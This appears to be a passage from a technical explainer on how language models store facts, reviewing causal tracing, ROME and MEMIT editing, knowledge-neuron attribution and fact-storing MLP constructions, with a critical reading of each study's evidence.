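indirect effect of a state = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

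*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a similar prompt, in which noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state then raised the probability to 0.4, that state's indirect effect would be 0.399.

Tracing is a form of activation patching in which noise replaces the second prompt. It is easy to apply to any fact because you don't need a matching landmark with the same number of tokens.

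### What tracing found in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0%, and noise lowered this by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected so close to the prediction. The effect at layer 15 was more surprising because it occurred only a third of the way up the model and often several words before the answer.

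The residual stream at layer 15 also holds what earlier layers wrote, so that layer alone doesn't account for the 8.7 points. To separate the contributions, Meng and colleagues also restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs, several adjacent layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6.

They then severed the MLP layers by saving the MLP outputs at the last subject token from the corrupted run, restoring a clean state at that token, and forcing the MLP layers above it to repeat their corrupted outputs. This made little difference for states in the higher layers, as expected if those states already contained the information later layers use, but states in the lowest layers lost their effect. Severing attention produced no such change. A clean early state therefore helps only if the middle MLP layers can process it.

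This is good evidence that those MLP layers do something necessary with the subject, but weaker evidence that they look up the city. The test could give the same result if a layer only identified the Space Needle as a famous tower and a later attention head supplied "Seattle".

### How much the trace depends on the method

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the MLP tracing on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise. The clear peak around layer 16 nearly disappeared. Across window sizes, noise gave a peak two to five times higher than swapping did.

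They suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the missing fact. In GPT-2 Small's task with Mary and John, the heads that copy the right name normally put 0.58 of their attention on it. After the names are swapped, the heads attend to the other name in the same way. After noise is added, they put 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other. Noise also has to be strong enough to work. Heimersheim and Nanda call its success highly sensitive to the noise level, although Meng and colleagues found their traces robust across several settings.

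Restoring several layers together also sharpens the peak. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, near layer 15. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. The layers in a window may together do something that none can do alone, or restoring them all may simply keep corrupted information out. In either case, a peak in a windowed trace can't be attributed to any single layer in the window.

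Even the importance of the last subject token depended partly on the score. With noise, its effect was 1.74 times that of the middle subject tokens when Zhang and Nanda measured probabilities, but 0.77 times when they measured logit differences. They don't conclude that the original traces are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise.

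The peak for one fact can also move with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These layers lie in the same broad region, but they vary too much to identify one as the layer that stores the fact.

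### ROME treats the output matrix as a linear memory

Meng and colleagues' second test uses Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes only the weights in one MLP layer's output matrix, W_out. They write vectors as columns, so let W be the transpose of W_out. Without the bias, the layer's output is then Wk, where k is the whole hidden vector after GELU.

Suppose the layer has to turn hidden vectors k₁, k₂, … into outputs v₁, v₂, …. Let K be the matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors, and V the matrix whose columns are the outputs. If there are more pairs than neurons, usually no W fits them all, but least squares gives the W that makes WK as close to V as possible. Such a W is a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. ROME assumes that training has made W roughly such a memory, and adds one more pair, (k\*, v\*), while disturbing the old ones as little as possible.

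The key k\* stands for the subject. To find it, Meng and colleagues place the subject after 50 short random pieces of text, record the hidden vector at its last token each time, and take the average. The value v\* stands for the new fact. They start from a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and use gradient descent to find an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris". A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were. The edited matrix is

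Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / [(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*]

Here C = KKᵀ measures how strongly neurons fire, alone and together, in ordinary text. The researchers estimate it from Wikipedia. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the layer returns exactly the new value for this subject. The change is called rank-one because it is the product of one column and one row.

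An invented layer with two neurons shows how the change is divided between them. Let k\* = (2, 1), and let r = v\* − Wk\* be the correction that the output needs. If C is the identity, neuron 1's output weights change by 0.4r and neuron 2's by 0.2r, so the correction for this subject is 2 × 0.4r + 1 × 0.2r = r. If neuron 1 is instead much more active in ordinary text, so that C is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, the changes become about 0.14r and 0.71r. The total correction for this subject is still r, but most of the change is now to the output weights of neuron 2, which is less active in other texts.

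In GPT-2 XL, the same formula can spread one fact over the output weights of all 6,400 neurons in the layer, so no single neuron has to represent the Space Needle.

### Two meanings of "key"

The 2020 paper by Geva and colleagues on key-value memories also speaks of keys and values, but means different objects.

| | Key-value memories (2020) | ROME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key | One neuron's input weights | The whole hidden vector for a subject |
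| Numbers in the key, GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Does the key change with the text? | No | Yes |
| Value | One neuron's output weights | The whole layer's output for that key |

A ROME key is thus the list of all the memory coefficients mᵢ, and a ROME value is the sum of all the contributions mᵢvᵢ. This account would match the per-neuron view if only one neuron fired for each subject, because k would then select a single column of W. Otherwise, as Meng and colleagues note, the two differ. They are separate hypotheses about the same algebra, so evidence that ROME works is not evidence that individual neurons store facts.

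### What the edits show

The researchers tested ROME on 7,500 false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's field was medicine". An edit counted as effective if the false answer became more likely than the true one. They also checked whether this held for paraphrases and whether similar subjects kept their true answers.

| GPT-2 XL | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
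| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After the Curie edit, the model generated text stating that Pierre Curie had invented the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, a mistake it had made before the edit. The edit affects output well beyond the exact wording that was edited, but it works in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is" doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

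Meng and colleagues also tried edits at each layer and at several token positions. Edits generalised best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to the location identified by tracing. They took this to confirm that the middle MLP layers store the facts.

ROME's success shows that one MLP layer can hold a new association that the rest of the model can use, but not that the old association was stored in the same place. Gradient descent optimizes v\* to produce the desired answer, and a strong enough signal at the right point might override whatever the other layers contribute.

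### Tracing barely predicts where to edit

The tracing and editing results matched when averaged across facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether they also match for individual facts, for example whether layer 17 is a good place to change a fact that tracing places there.

They used GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and selected 652 facts that it completed correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP layers, restoring five adjacent layers at a time, and took the largest effect over all tokens as the layer's score. Then they edited the fact with ROME at layer 6, the usual choice, and at eight other layers from 1 to 28 (counting from 1). Both of their measures equal 1 for complete success. The tracing effect is the recovery formula used earlier for patching, with the probability of the true answer in place of the logit difference. The measure for edits is

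rewrite score = [P(new answer, after) − P(new answer, before)] / [1 − P(new answer, before)]

Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that the usual editing methods change, but edits in that range still worked on them. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

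Those last figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across all of these, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

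Tracing added the most predictive power in a version called Fact Forcing, in which the edit has to make the model give the true answer even though noise has been added to the subject. This is almost the same situation as in tracing, so tracing should predict edit success best here. Even so, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. The results also held with GPT-2 XL, with another dataset, with other window sizes, and when tracing used only the last subject token.

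### Can the storage claim survive?

Before this result, Meng and colleagues had conjectured in the ROME paper that any fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle MLP layers. That would explain why a new fact works in layer 6 when the old one was in layer 9. But it would also mean that a successful edit is weak evidence of where the old fact was stored, which is what the edits were meant to confirm.

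The other idea is that a fact is spread over several layers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, repeated the severing test on GPT-J and found that MLP layers 3 to 8 (counting from 0) were important. Each adds something to the residual stream at the last subject token, and attention later reads the sum. Their method, MEMIT, therefore spreads each edit over all six layers. After 10,000 edits of real-world facts, GPT-J got 96.7% of the facts right with MEMIT, compared with 21.0% when ROME made the edits one at a time.

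Storage across several layers is plausible and fits the weak single-layer peaks that Zhang and Nanda saw. But it doesn't justify using tracing as a guide to individual facts. Hase and colleagues tested MEMIT and also fine-tuned the same five layers that were restored in tracing, and neither method made the tracing and editing results agree more closely.

Their own explanation, similar to the first reply, is that many layers could store a fact, some happen to do so, and an edit to another layer can override them. They find this puzzling because freely swapping a transformer's layers damages it. Meng and colleagues had cited work in which reordering layers did little harm, so the two groups start from different views of how interchangeable the layers are.

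The simplest conclusion is that the two methods measure different things. Tracing measures where restoring a clean activation during a run is enough to bring back the answer, while editing measures where changing the weights is enough to produce a different answer. The weights that originally produced the fact could be upstream of the location found by tracing and far from the one found by editing. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of the last subject token, where ROME works best on average.

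Later evidence supports treating the two separately. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a case outside factual recall, where the best edit at a single attention head made a model as truthful as fine-tuning all its weights did, even though the claim that truthfulness was located there clearly failed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the average results of the two methods agreed almost perfectly in LLaDA (correlation 0.98) but much less in Dream (0.33), so even the match between averages depends on the model.

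### Early MLP layers enrich the subject and attention extracts the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how an answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. The study used about 1,200 facts in each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

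Preventing the last token in GPT-2 XL from attending to the subject over a window of nine layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60% when the window was in the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), cut the probability by 35% to 45% when the window was in earlier layers. Information about the relation thus seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does.

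By then the subject's last token carries a lot of information. After 40 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, projecting the residual stream at the end of "Iron Man" onto the vocabulary gives "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark" among the top tokens. The researchers collected uncommon words from Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and measured the share of the top 50 tokens that were among them. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%.

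They then set the outputs of ten consecutive layers at that token to zero. Removing early MLP outputs lowered the share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. Most of the enrichment therefore comes from early MLP layers. But the 88% probably overstates how much of this enrichment is factual memory, because setting outputs to zero is a severe change, and when the ten layers include the first, the model also loses its main source of information about the token's identity.

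The extraction mostly happens in attention. In 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention layer's output at the last token had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Attention wasn't just copying the subject's most prominent attribute, since the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own projection. Extraction also depended on the enrichment, since giving attention the subject's state from an early layer reduced the extraction rate by up to half.

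Attention weights seem to store some facts. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights, projected onto the vocabulary, mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. About 150 heads did this, some for hundreds of subjects. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that research on editing has nevertheless concentrated on MLP layers.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) adds that the heads promote many possible answers. For a prompt of the form "[athlete] plays the sport of", some heads read the athlete's name and promote facts about the athlete, whether or not they answer the prompt. Others read "plays the sport of" and promote many sports. Mixed heads do both. The right answer can score highest because it is promoted both as a fact about the athlete and as a sport, much as "horse" scored highest earlier with moderate scores from two neurons.

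On this account, several early MLP layers add "Seattle" or something that leads to it, along with much else about the Space Needle. Later attention heads select the information about location and sometimes supply part of the link to Seattle, so it's too simple to say that an MLP layer stores "the Space Needle is in Seattle". This would also help explain why tracing finds a broad early site and why an edit at many different layers can succeed. Anything that adds a strong enough "Paris" to the subject's state before attention reads it could change the answer.

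### Holding facts without one neuron for each

If a layer stores facts, it doesn't need a separate neuron for each one. Researchers have shown this by calculating weights that let an MLP layer store any given list of facts.

In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) treat a list of facts as a table that assigns one of V answers to each of F inputs. A layer stores the table if, for every input, its output has a larger dot product with the right answer's vector than with any other. There are V^F possible tables, so specifying one takes F log₂V bits. If each weight can hold only a fixed number of bits, the number of weights in any such layer has to grow at least in proportion to F log V.

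Using one neuron per fact is much less efficient. Storing F facts this way takes F neurons, each with about d input weights and d output weights, so the number of weights N grows like dF. For GPT-2 Small, d is 768, whereas specifying one token from its vocabulary takes only log₂ of the vocabulary size, or 15.6 bits. If, for illustration, every weight held one usable bit, the 4.7 million weights of an MLP layer could specify at most about 300,000 one-token answers, or nearly 100 per neuron.

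Facts can share neurons, as in a layer with four neurons that holds six facts, A to F. Each fact switches on a different pair of neurons, both with an activation of 1. The answers' vectors, a to f, have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

| Neuron | Facts that switch it on | Output weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B, C | a + b + c |
| 2 | A, D, E | a + d + e |
| 3 | B, D, F | b + d + f |
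| 4 | C, E, F | c + e + f |

Fact A switches on neurons 1 and 2, and the layer writes 2a + b + c + d + e. The right answer scores 2 and no other answer scores more than 1. The same holds for the other five facts. No neuron is specific to one fact, and projecting neuron 1's output weights onto the vocabulary would give three unrelated answers. Ablating neuron 1 leaves a + d + e for fact A, so three answers tie. The key to fact A, in ROME's sense of the word, is the pair of activations.

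Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, analyse layers built on this principle. They split the right answer's lead over a rival into a signal, which comes from the fact itself, and cross-talk, which comes from the other facts in the layer. In the example the signal is 2, the cross-talk is −1 for a rival that shares a neuron, and the lead is 1. For n neurons and randomly spread input and answer vectors, they prove that the smallest lead is at least

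1 − c√(F log F / (nd))

where c is a constant and there are as many answers as facts. The lead stays positive as long as nd is larger than c²F log F. The number of weights is proportional to nd, so

N = Θ(F log F)

where Θ means "grows in proportion to". This matches the lower limit. The number of neurons then grows like (F log F)/d, instead of F. Vectors that cluster together, as those in real models do, make cross-talk worse and raise the cost.

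A positive lead isn't enough inside a transformer, because attention never delivers exactly the input the layer was built for. Garcia and colleagues inserted fact-storing layers into a one-layer transformer and found that a layer could hold every fact when tested alone, while the transformer still got many of them wrong. The transformer's accuracy matched the layer's only once the leads were well above zero. Testing a layer on isolated inputs can therefore overestimate what the model can recall.

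Dugan and colleagues reach the same growth rate with a different construction, provided the answer vectors are not too tightly clustered. Their layer first computes a short code for the answer, then expands it with a random matrix. The first step uses the gated MLPs found in newer models. In their simplest case, each input has a 1 in one coordinate and a −1 in another. The 1 switches on one neuron, and the −1 selects which of that neuron's weights to return. With four coordinates, four neurons can return 12 arbitrary numbers. The method also works for ungated layers such as GPT-2's, with an arbitrarily small error.

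These designs use calculated weights rather than trained ones, so they show what a layer can do but don't establish what GPT-2 does. The best reason to think that trained models also share neurons between facts is their efficiency. Dugan and colleagues cite several studies in which language models stored facts at the best possible growth rate, which one neuron per fact can't achieve. Layers trained by gradient descent also needed six to ten times fewer weights than the best design by Garcia and colleagues.

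A layer can still dedicate neurons to particular facts if it has enough of them. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) builds a layer with three neurons for every possible subject-answer pair, because that makes the mathematics of training easier to follow. With 1,000 subjects and 100 answers, the layer would need 300,000 neurons, about as many as GPT-2 XL has in total.

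In a small enough model, one can test whether a layer stores facts by replacing it with one that holds different facts. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to name each book's author, using a frozen MLP layer that held the facts. They swapped in a layer with 10% of the authors changed, without further training. The combined score for new answers, unchanged answers and paraphrases was 0.999, compared with 0.550 for the best existing editing method, and perplexity on the other words rose by only 2%. Such a clean swap isn't possible in GPT-2 XL, because many of its MLP layers add information about the same subject and some of its attention heads hold part of the answer.

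## Testing whether single neurons store a fact

An MLP layer can hold more facts than it has neurons, but a trained model might still store a particular fact in a few dedicated neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed a way to find such neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. They used BERT-base, which, like GPT-2 Small, has 12 MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each. Unlike GPT-2, BERT predicts a masked token from the text on both sides of it.

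### Integrated gradients for one neuron

Take the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___". Let P(a) be the probability that BERT gives to "Dublin" when you fix one neuron's activation at a, and let m be the activation the neuron takes on its own. Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients, as Arora and colleagues later did in Llama, but moved the activation up from zero instead of from its value on another prompt. The neuron's attribution score is

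score = m ∫₀¹ P′(αm) dα

where P′ is the slope of P. They approximated the integral with 20 steps:

score ≈ (m/20) × [P′(m/20) + P′(2m/20) + … + P′(m)]

Suppose m is 2 and P(a) = 0.2 + 0.05a², so the probability is 0.2 with the neuron off and 0.4 at its natural activation. The slope is 0.1a. It averages 0.105 over the 20 steps, which gives a score of 0.21, compared with 0.20 for the exact integral. Multiplying the natural activation by the slope at that point would give 0.40, twice the neuron's real effect.

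When only one neuron's activation changes, the exact score equals P(2) − P(0), the probability lost by setting the neuron to zero, because integrating a slope gives the total change. Gradients save time only if you scale many neurons together and get all their slopes from one backward pass. Dai and colleagues almost certainly did this, since they needed 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, far too little for 20 passes for each of 36,864 neurons. A neuron's score is then its share of a joint effect, which can differ from the effect of removing that neuron alone. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, recommends gradient scores for a first search but not as proof that the model depends on a neuron, partly because later layers can offset its influence.

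### The filter across paraphrases

A neuron with a high score on one prompt may only be supporting that sentence's grammar, so Dai and colleagues wrote each fact in several ways. Their 27,738 facts covered 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 templates per relation. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons that appeared in more than a set share of the prompts for the same fact, starting at 70% and adjusting in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five.

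This left 4.13 neurons per fact, but the researchers tuned the filter to give a number in that range, so it isn't evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts about the same relation, such as two countries' capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts about different relations. The filter can't remove a neuron that helps with every prompt, but the low overlap between different relations suggests that few such neurons got through in BERT.

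Most of the neurons were in the topmost layers. However, the search covered only the position of the blank, so it couldn't find neurons that act on the subject's name, where the early MLP layers of GPT-2 XL add information about the subject.

### Suppressing and amplifying the neurons

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average. This is a relative change, so a probability of 0.50 would drop to about 0.35. Doubling their activations raised the probability by 31.17%. As a comparison, Dai and colleagues applied the same filter to the most active neurons. Zeroing those lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%.

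Attribution is clearly a better guide than activation, but the test is partly circular because the researchers chose neurons whose removal should lower the probability, and then removed them. Choosing neurons on some paraphrases and testing them on others would have been more convincing.

Dai and colleagues used random neurons as a control in only one experiment, on rewriting facts. They subtracted the old answer's embedding from the selected neurons' values and added eight times the embedding of a new answer. The model then ranked the new answer first in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed the same number of random neurons. But a random neuron is usually almost inactive, so changing its value has little effect. Random neurons with similar activations to the selected ones would be a fairer control.

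The best evidence that the neurons are specific comes from sentences collected from the web. With the answer blanked out, the neurons' activation averaged 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, and 0.019 on sentences that contained only the subject. The neurons for Ireland's capital averaged 5.77 on a sentence stating that Dublin is the capital, but 1.27 on one calling Dublin an iconic destination in Ireland. They evidently respond to more than the two names, though they might just be detecting the word "capital".

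### The same method finds neurons for grammar

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", and searched for neurons that support the correct form. In BERT they found neuron 1094 in layer 9 for "these" and "those", and neuron 2096 in layer 10 for "this" and "that". Setting neuron 1094 to zero also made "both", "several" and other plural words less likely, although the search had used only the four demonstratives.

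In BERT, attribution scores were about as concentrated for grammar as for facts, and the neurons identified for each lay mostly in the topmost layers. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns", or regularities in which words go together, rather than knowledge. Zeroing the identified neurons changed at most 5.2% of BERT's grammatical choices. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

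The neurons also followed word frequency more closely than grammatical rules. Zeroing the plural neuron made "scattered" less likely, even though "scattered rioting" is correct. ROME edits to MLP weights were similarly tied to particular words. After an edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

This is a strong argument against inferring from attribution that neurons store a fact, but a weaker one against the claim that they do. Any ranking of neurons by their influence on an answer will have some at the top, whether the answer depends on grammar or on a fact. Finding neurons for grammar therefore doesn't show that other neurons store no facts. The toothache example depends partly on what counts as knowledge. A few neurons could store a link from "toothache" to "dentist" without storing one from "tooth pain" to "dentist".

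The resemblance between grammar and facts is also weaker in GPT-2. Niu and colleagues measured how similar the attribution scores were from prompt to prompt, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The table gives the range of similarities for determiner-noun agreement and for the factual relations.

| Model | Agreement | Facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.55 to 0.67 | 0.21 to 0.87 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 to 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.76 |

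In GPT-2, even the least consistent factual relation scored higher than any of the agreement tests.

### The case for specialised neurons

A neuron may hold part of a fact even if the answer survives its removal, because the model may have another way to reach it. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for such alternatives in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 facts for each model. For each fact, they searched for a small set of layers that was enough to process the subject, and gave the remaining layers activations from a different subject. The sets averaged about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding as one. For about 80% of the facts, a different set, usually deeper and longer, also produced the right answer. This makes it harder to interpret a removal test that leaves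 the answer unchanged. But the experiment tested whole layers, not neurons, and it isn't clear whether the models use these alternatives when nobody intervenes.

Qwen2.5-7B provides more direct evidence for specialised neurons. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons that respond to one person, place or organisation, whatever the rest of the prompt says. For each of 200 well-known names, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and picked the neuron whose activation at the end of the name was the highest and most consistent. In 99% of cases, this neuron was in layers 0 to 5.

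Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced a normalised score for recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 names, this kind of intervention damaged recall about that name without disrupting the model generally. The researchers then replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X an average state for named entities, and set the one neuron to an activation based on the real name. The right answer was among the top five tokens for 63.3% of the 109 questions that the model could already answer, compared with 1.8% when they used another name's neuron. For Obama, most misspellings and variants of the name led to the same neuron.

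These controls are much stronger than those for BERT, but the interventions were also severe. Multiplying by −3 does more than remove a neuron, and in GPT-2 it would produce activations far below the minimum of −0.17. For the questions about X, the researchers chose the intervention strength separately for each name, from a range of up to 200. Some of the neurons may also respond to a word rather than to what it names. For example, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other model families.

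Even if all these neurons are real, they are evidence that a single neuron can identify a subject, not that it can store a fact. The Obama neuron, for example, helps the model recall his wife's name and much else about him.

### The last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) tested the claim about knowledge neurons on layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Balogh sorted 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons into named groups. The remaining neurons, about 3,040 by the paper's count, are hard to label individually.

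Balogh had found the starting point for these groups in an earlier paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, by comparing tokens for which a linear function could nearly reproduce the layer's output with tokens for which it couldn't. Neuron 2123 fired on 0.4% of the nearly linear tokens and 80.7% of the most nonlinear ones. Seven "consensus" neurons showed the opposite pattern. Neuron 2123 fired more often when fewer of them fired, and its firing rate varied by 94.3 percentage points depending on how many did. In 1,000 random choices of eight neurons with similar firing rates, the widest range was 53.5 points, and a model with random weights didn't show this pattern.

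Balogh calls the strong firing of neuron 2123 the exception path, which covers 11.3% of tokens. Twenty of the named neurons, including neuron 2123, form three groups on this path.

| Group | Neurons | Share of output norm on the exception path | Change in perplexity when zeroed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core | 5 | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | 4% | −0.3% |

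The core neurons nearly always fire together and push the prediction towards common tokens such as "the", "in" and the comma. Like the suppression neurons that other researchers found in late layers, the differentiators mostly lower the scores of wrong candidates. The contrast between the 54% share of the norm and the 0.2% change in perplexity shows that a large contribution can have a small effect. But the gap is partly because the share of the norm covers only the exception path, while the perplexity change is averaged over all tokens. Where few consensus neurons fired, removing the core raised perplexity by 2.4%.

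The size of the exception path is uncertain too. *Darkness Visible* reports that neuron 2123 fires strongly, with an activation above 1.0, on 11.3% of tokens. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* reports 6.2% at that threshold and 11.3% at a threshold of 0.1, although both papers use Wikipedia text from WikiText-103.

Balogh then ran the attribution method of Dai and colleagues on 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons in layer 11 for each. On average, 7.3 of them were among the 27 named neurons, about 40 times as many as random selection would give. Balogh concedes that this baseline is too easy, because the named neurons are already influential. The better evidence is that eight of the named neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. A neuron that ranks highly for facts about Paris, Jupiter and the chemical symbol for gold is unlikely to store any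 one of them.

The grammar results of Niu and colleagues support this. They linked neurons 1611, 2044 and 2910 in layer 11 of GPT-2 to the choice of "himself" over "herself", and neuron 2173 to singular verbs. The first three are among Balogh's five core neurons, and neuron 2173 is a differentiator. Attribution leads to some of the same neurons for facts and for grammar, as expected if these neurons have a general influence on the output.

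Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the right answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, barely changed for two, and fell for one. Balogh concludes that these neurons push the prediction towards common words and interfere with facts that attention has already supplied. Balogh therefore calls them "routing infrastructure" rather than fact storage.

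The rise is puzzling. If a positive score were exactly the probability lost by zeroing a neuron, zeroing any one of the top-scoring neurons would lower the probability, and zeroing all 20 could raise it only if they interacted strongly. Perhaps the ranking used the absolute value of the scores, which would include neurons that lower the answer's probability. Scaling many neurons together could also have made the scores differ from the effects of removal. Dai and colleagues kept only neurons with clearly positive scores that also passed the paraphrase filter, so Balogh's test may not have removed the same kind of neuron.

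Balogh ran two further experiments to look for facts in the layer. For five pairs of countries and capitals, Balogh copied the top 20 activations from one prompt into the other, but this never transferred the capital. Balogh also added up the contributions of the unnamed neurons on 160 factual prompts, largest first, and the right answer reached the top ten in only 18 cases. The right answer ranked high when few continuations made sense, as with "300,000 km per", but "Paris" ranked 6,092nd on a prompt about France.

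This is decent evidence against treating high-scoring neurons in layer 11 as stores of particular facts. However, it covers only one layer of one small model, uses 20 prompts for the main tests, and includes no comparison with removing random neurons. It also doesn't test recall in the middle layers, where Balogh accepts that MLP layers may promote the right attributes. ROME edits those middle layers, so the paper's suggestion that ROME edits routing goes beyond these results. Even "routing" only describes which neurons fire together, because zeroing neuron 2123 changes perplexity by less than 0.1%.

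### Neurons that write the answer and neurons that trigger them

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, searched GPT-2 Large and Llama 7B for neurons that raise the answer's score, which they call value neurons, and for the neurons that activate them, which they call query neurons.

For a value neuron, they measure how much its contribution raises the log probability of the answer w:

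score = log p(w | x + mᵢvᵢ) − log p(w | x)

Here x is the residual stream just before the MLP layer adds its output, projected directly onto the vocabulary. Using the logarithm gives more credit to neurons that act while the answer is still unlikely. A neuron that raises the answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 scores 0.69, while one that raises it from 0.50 to 0.51 scores 0.02.

Yu and Ananiadou compared ways of choosing neurons by zeroing the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons in GPT-2 Large for each of 1,350 questions. The answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months.

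| How they chose the ten neurons | Average probability of the answer after zeroing |
| --- | --- |
| No neurons zeroed | 7.1% |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% |
| Size of activation | 8.6% |
| Size of activation times length of value | 8.1% |

Ten of the 184,320 neurons accounted for about half of the answer's probability, while removing the most active neurons raised that probability slightly. The length of a neuron's contribution predicted its effect on the answer no better than its activation did, which agrees with Balogh's result for the core neurons.

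Many value neurons were not specific to one fact. The top tokens of neuron 3771 in layer 29 include "Chile", "Finland", "Ireland" and "Latvia", so it seems to promote countries in general. For each type of answer, between 48 and 137 neurons ranked among the top 300 for more than half of the questions. A neuron like 3771 could matter for the answer "Finland" without storing anything specific to Finland.

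Yu and Ananiadou find query neurons by taking the dot product of a neuron's contribution with the key of a value neuron, mᵢ(vᵢ·kⱼ). This method finds early neurons that vocabulary projection misses. They found that early and middle MLP layers mostly activate units inside attention heads, and these units activate the late MLP neurons that promote the answer. Few query neurons had top tokens with an obvious link to the answer.

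Zeroing 1,000 query neurons for each question lowered the answer's probability by about 95% in GPT-2 Large, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random neurons. This doesn't show that the query neurons hold the facts. For all six types of answer, layer 0 ranked first among the layers that activate the attention units. Damaging that layer would hurt nearly any prediction in GPT-2. Random neurons from the same layers as the query neurons would have been a better control.

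### A checklist for a storage claim

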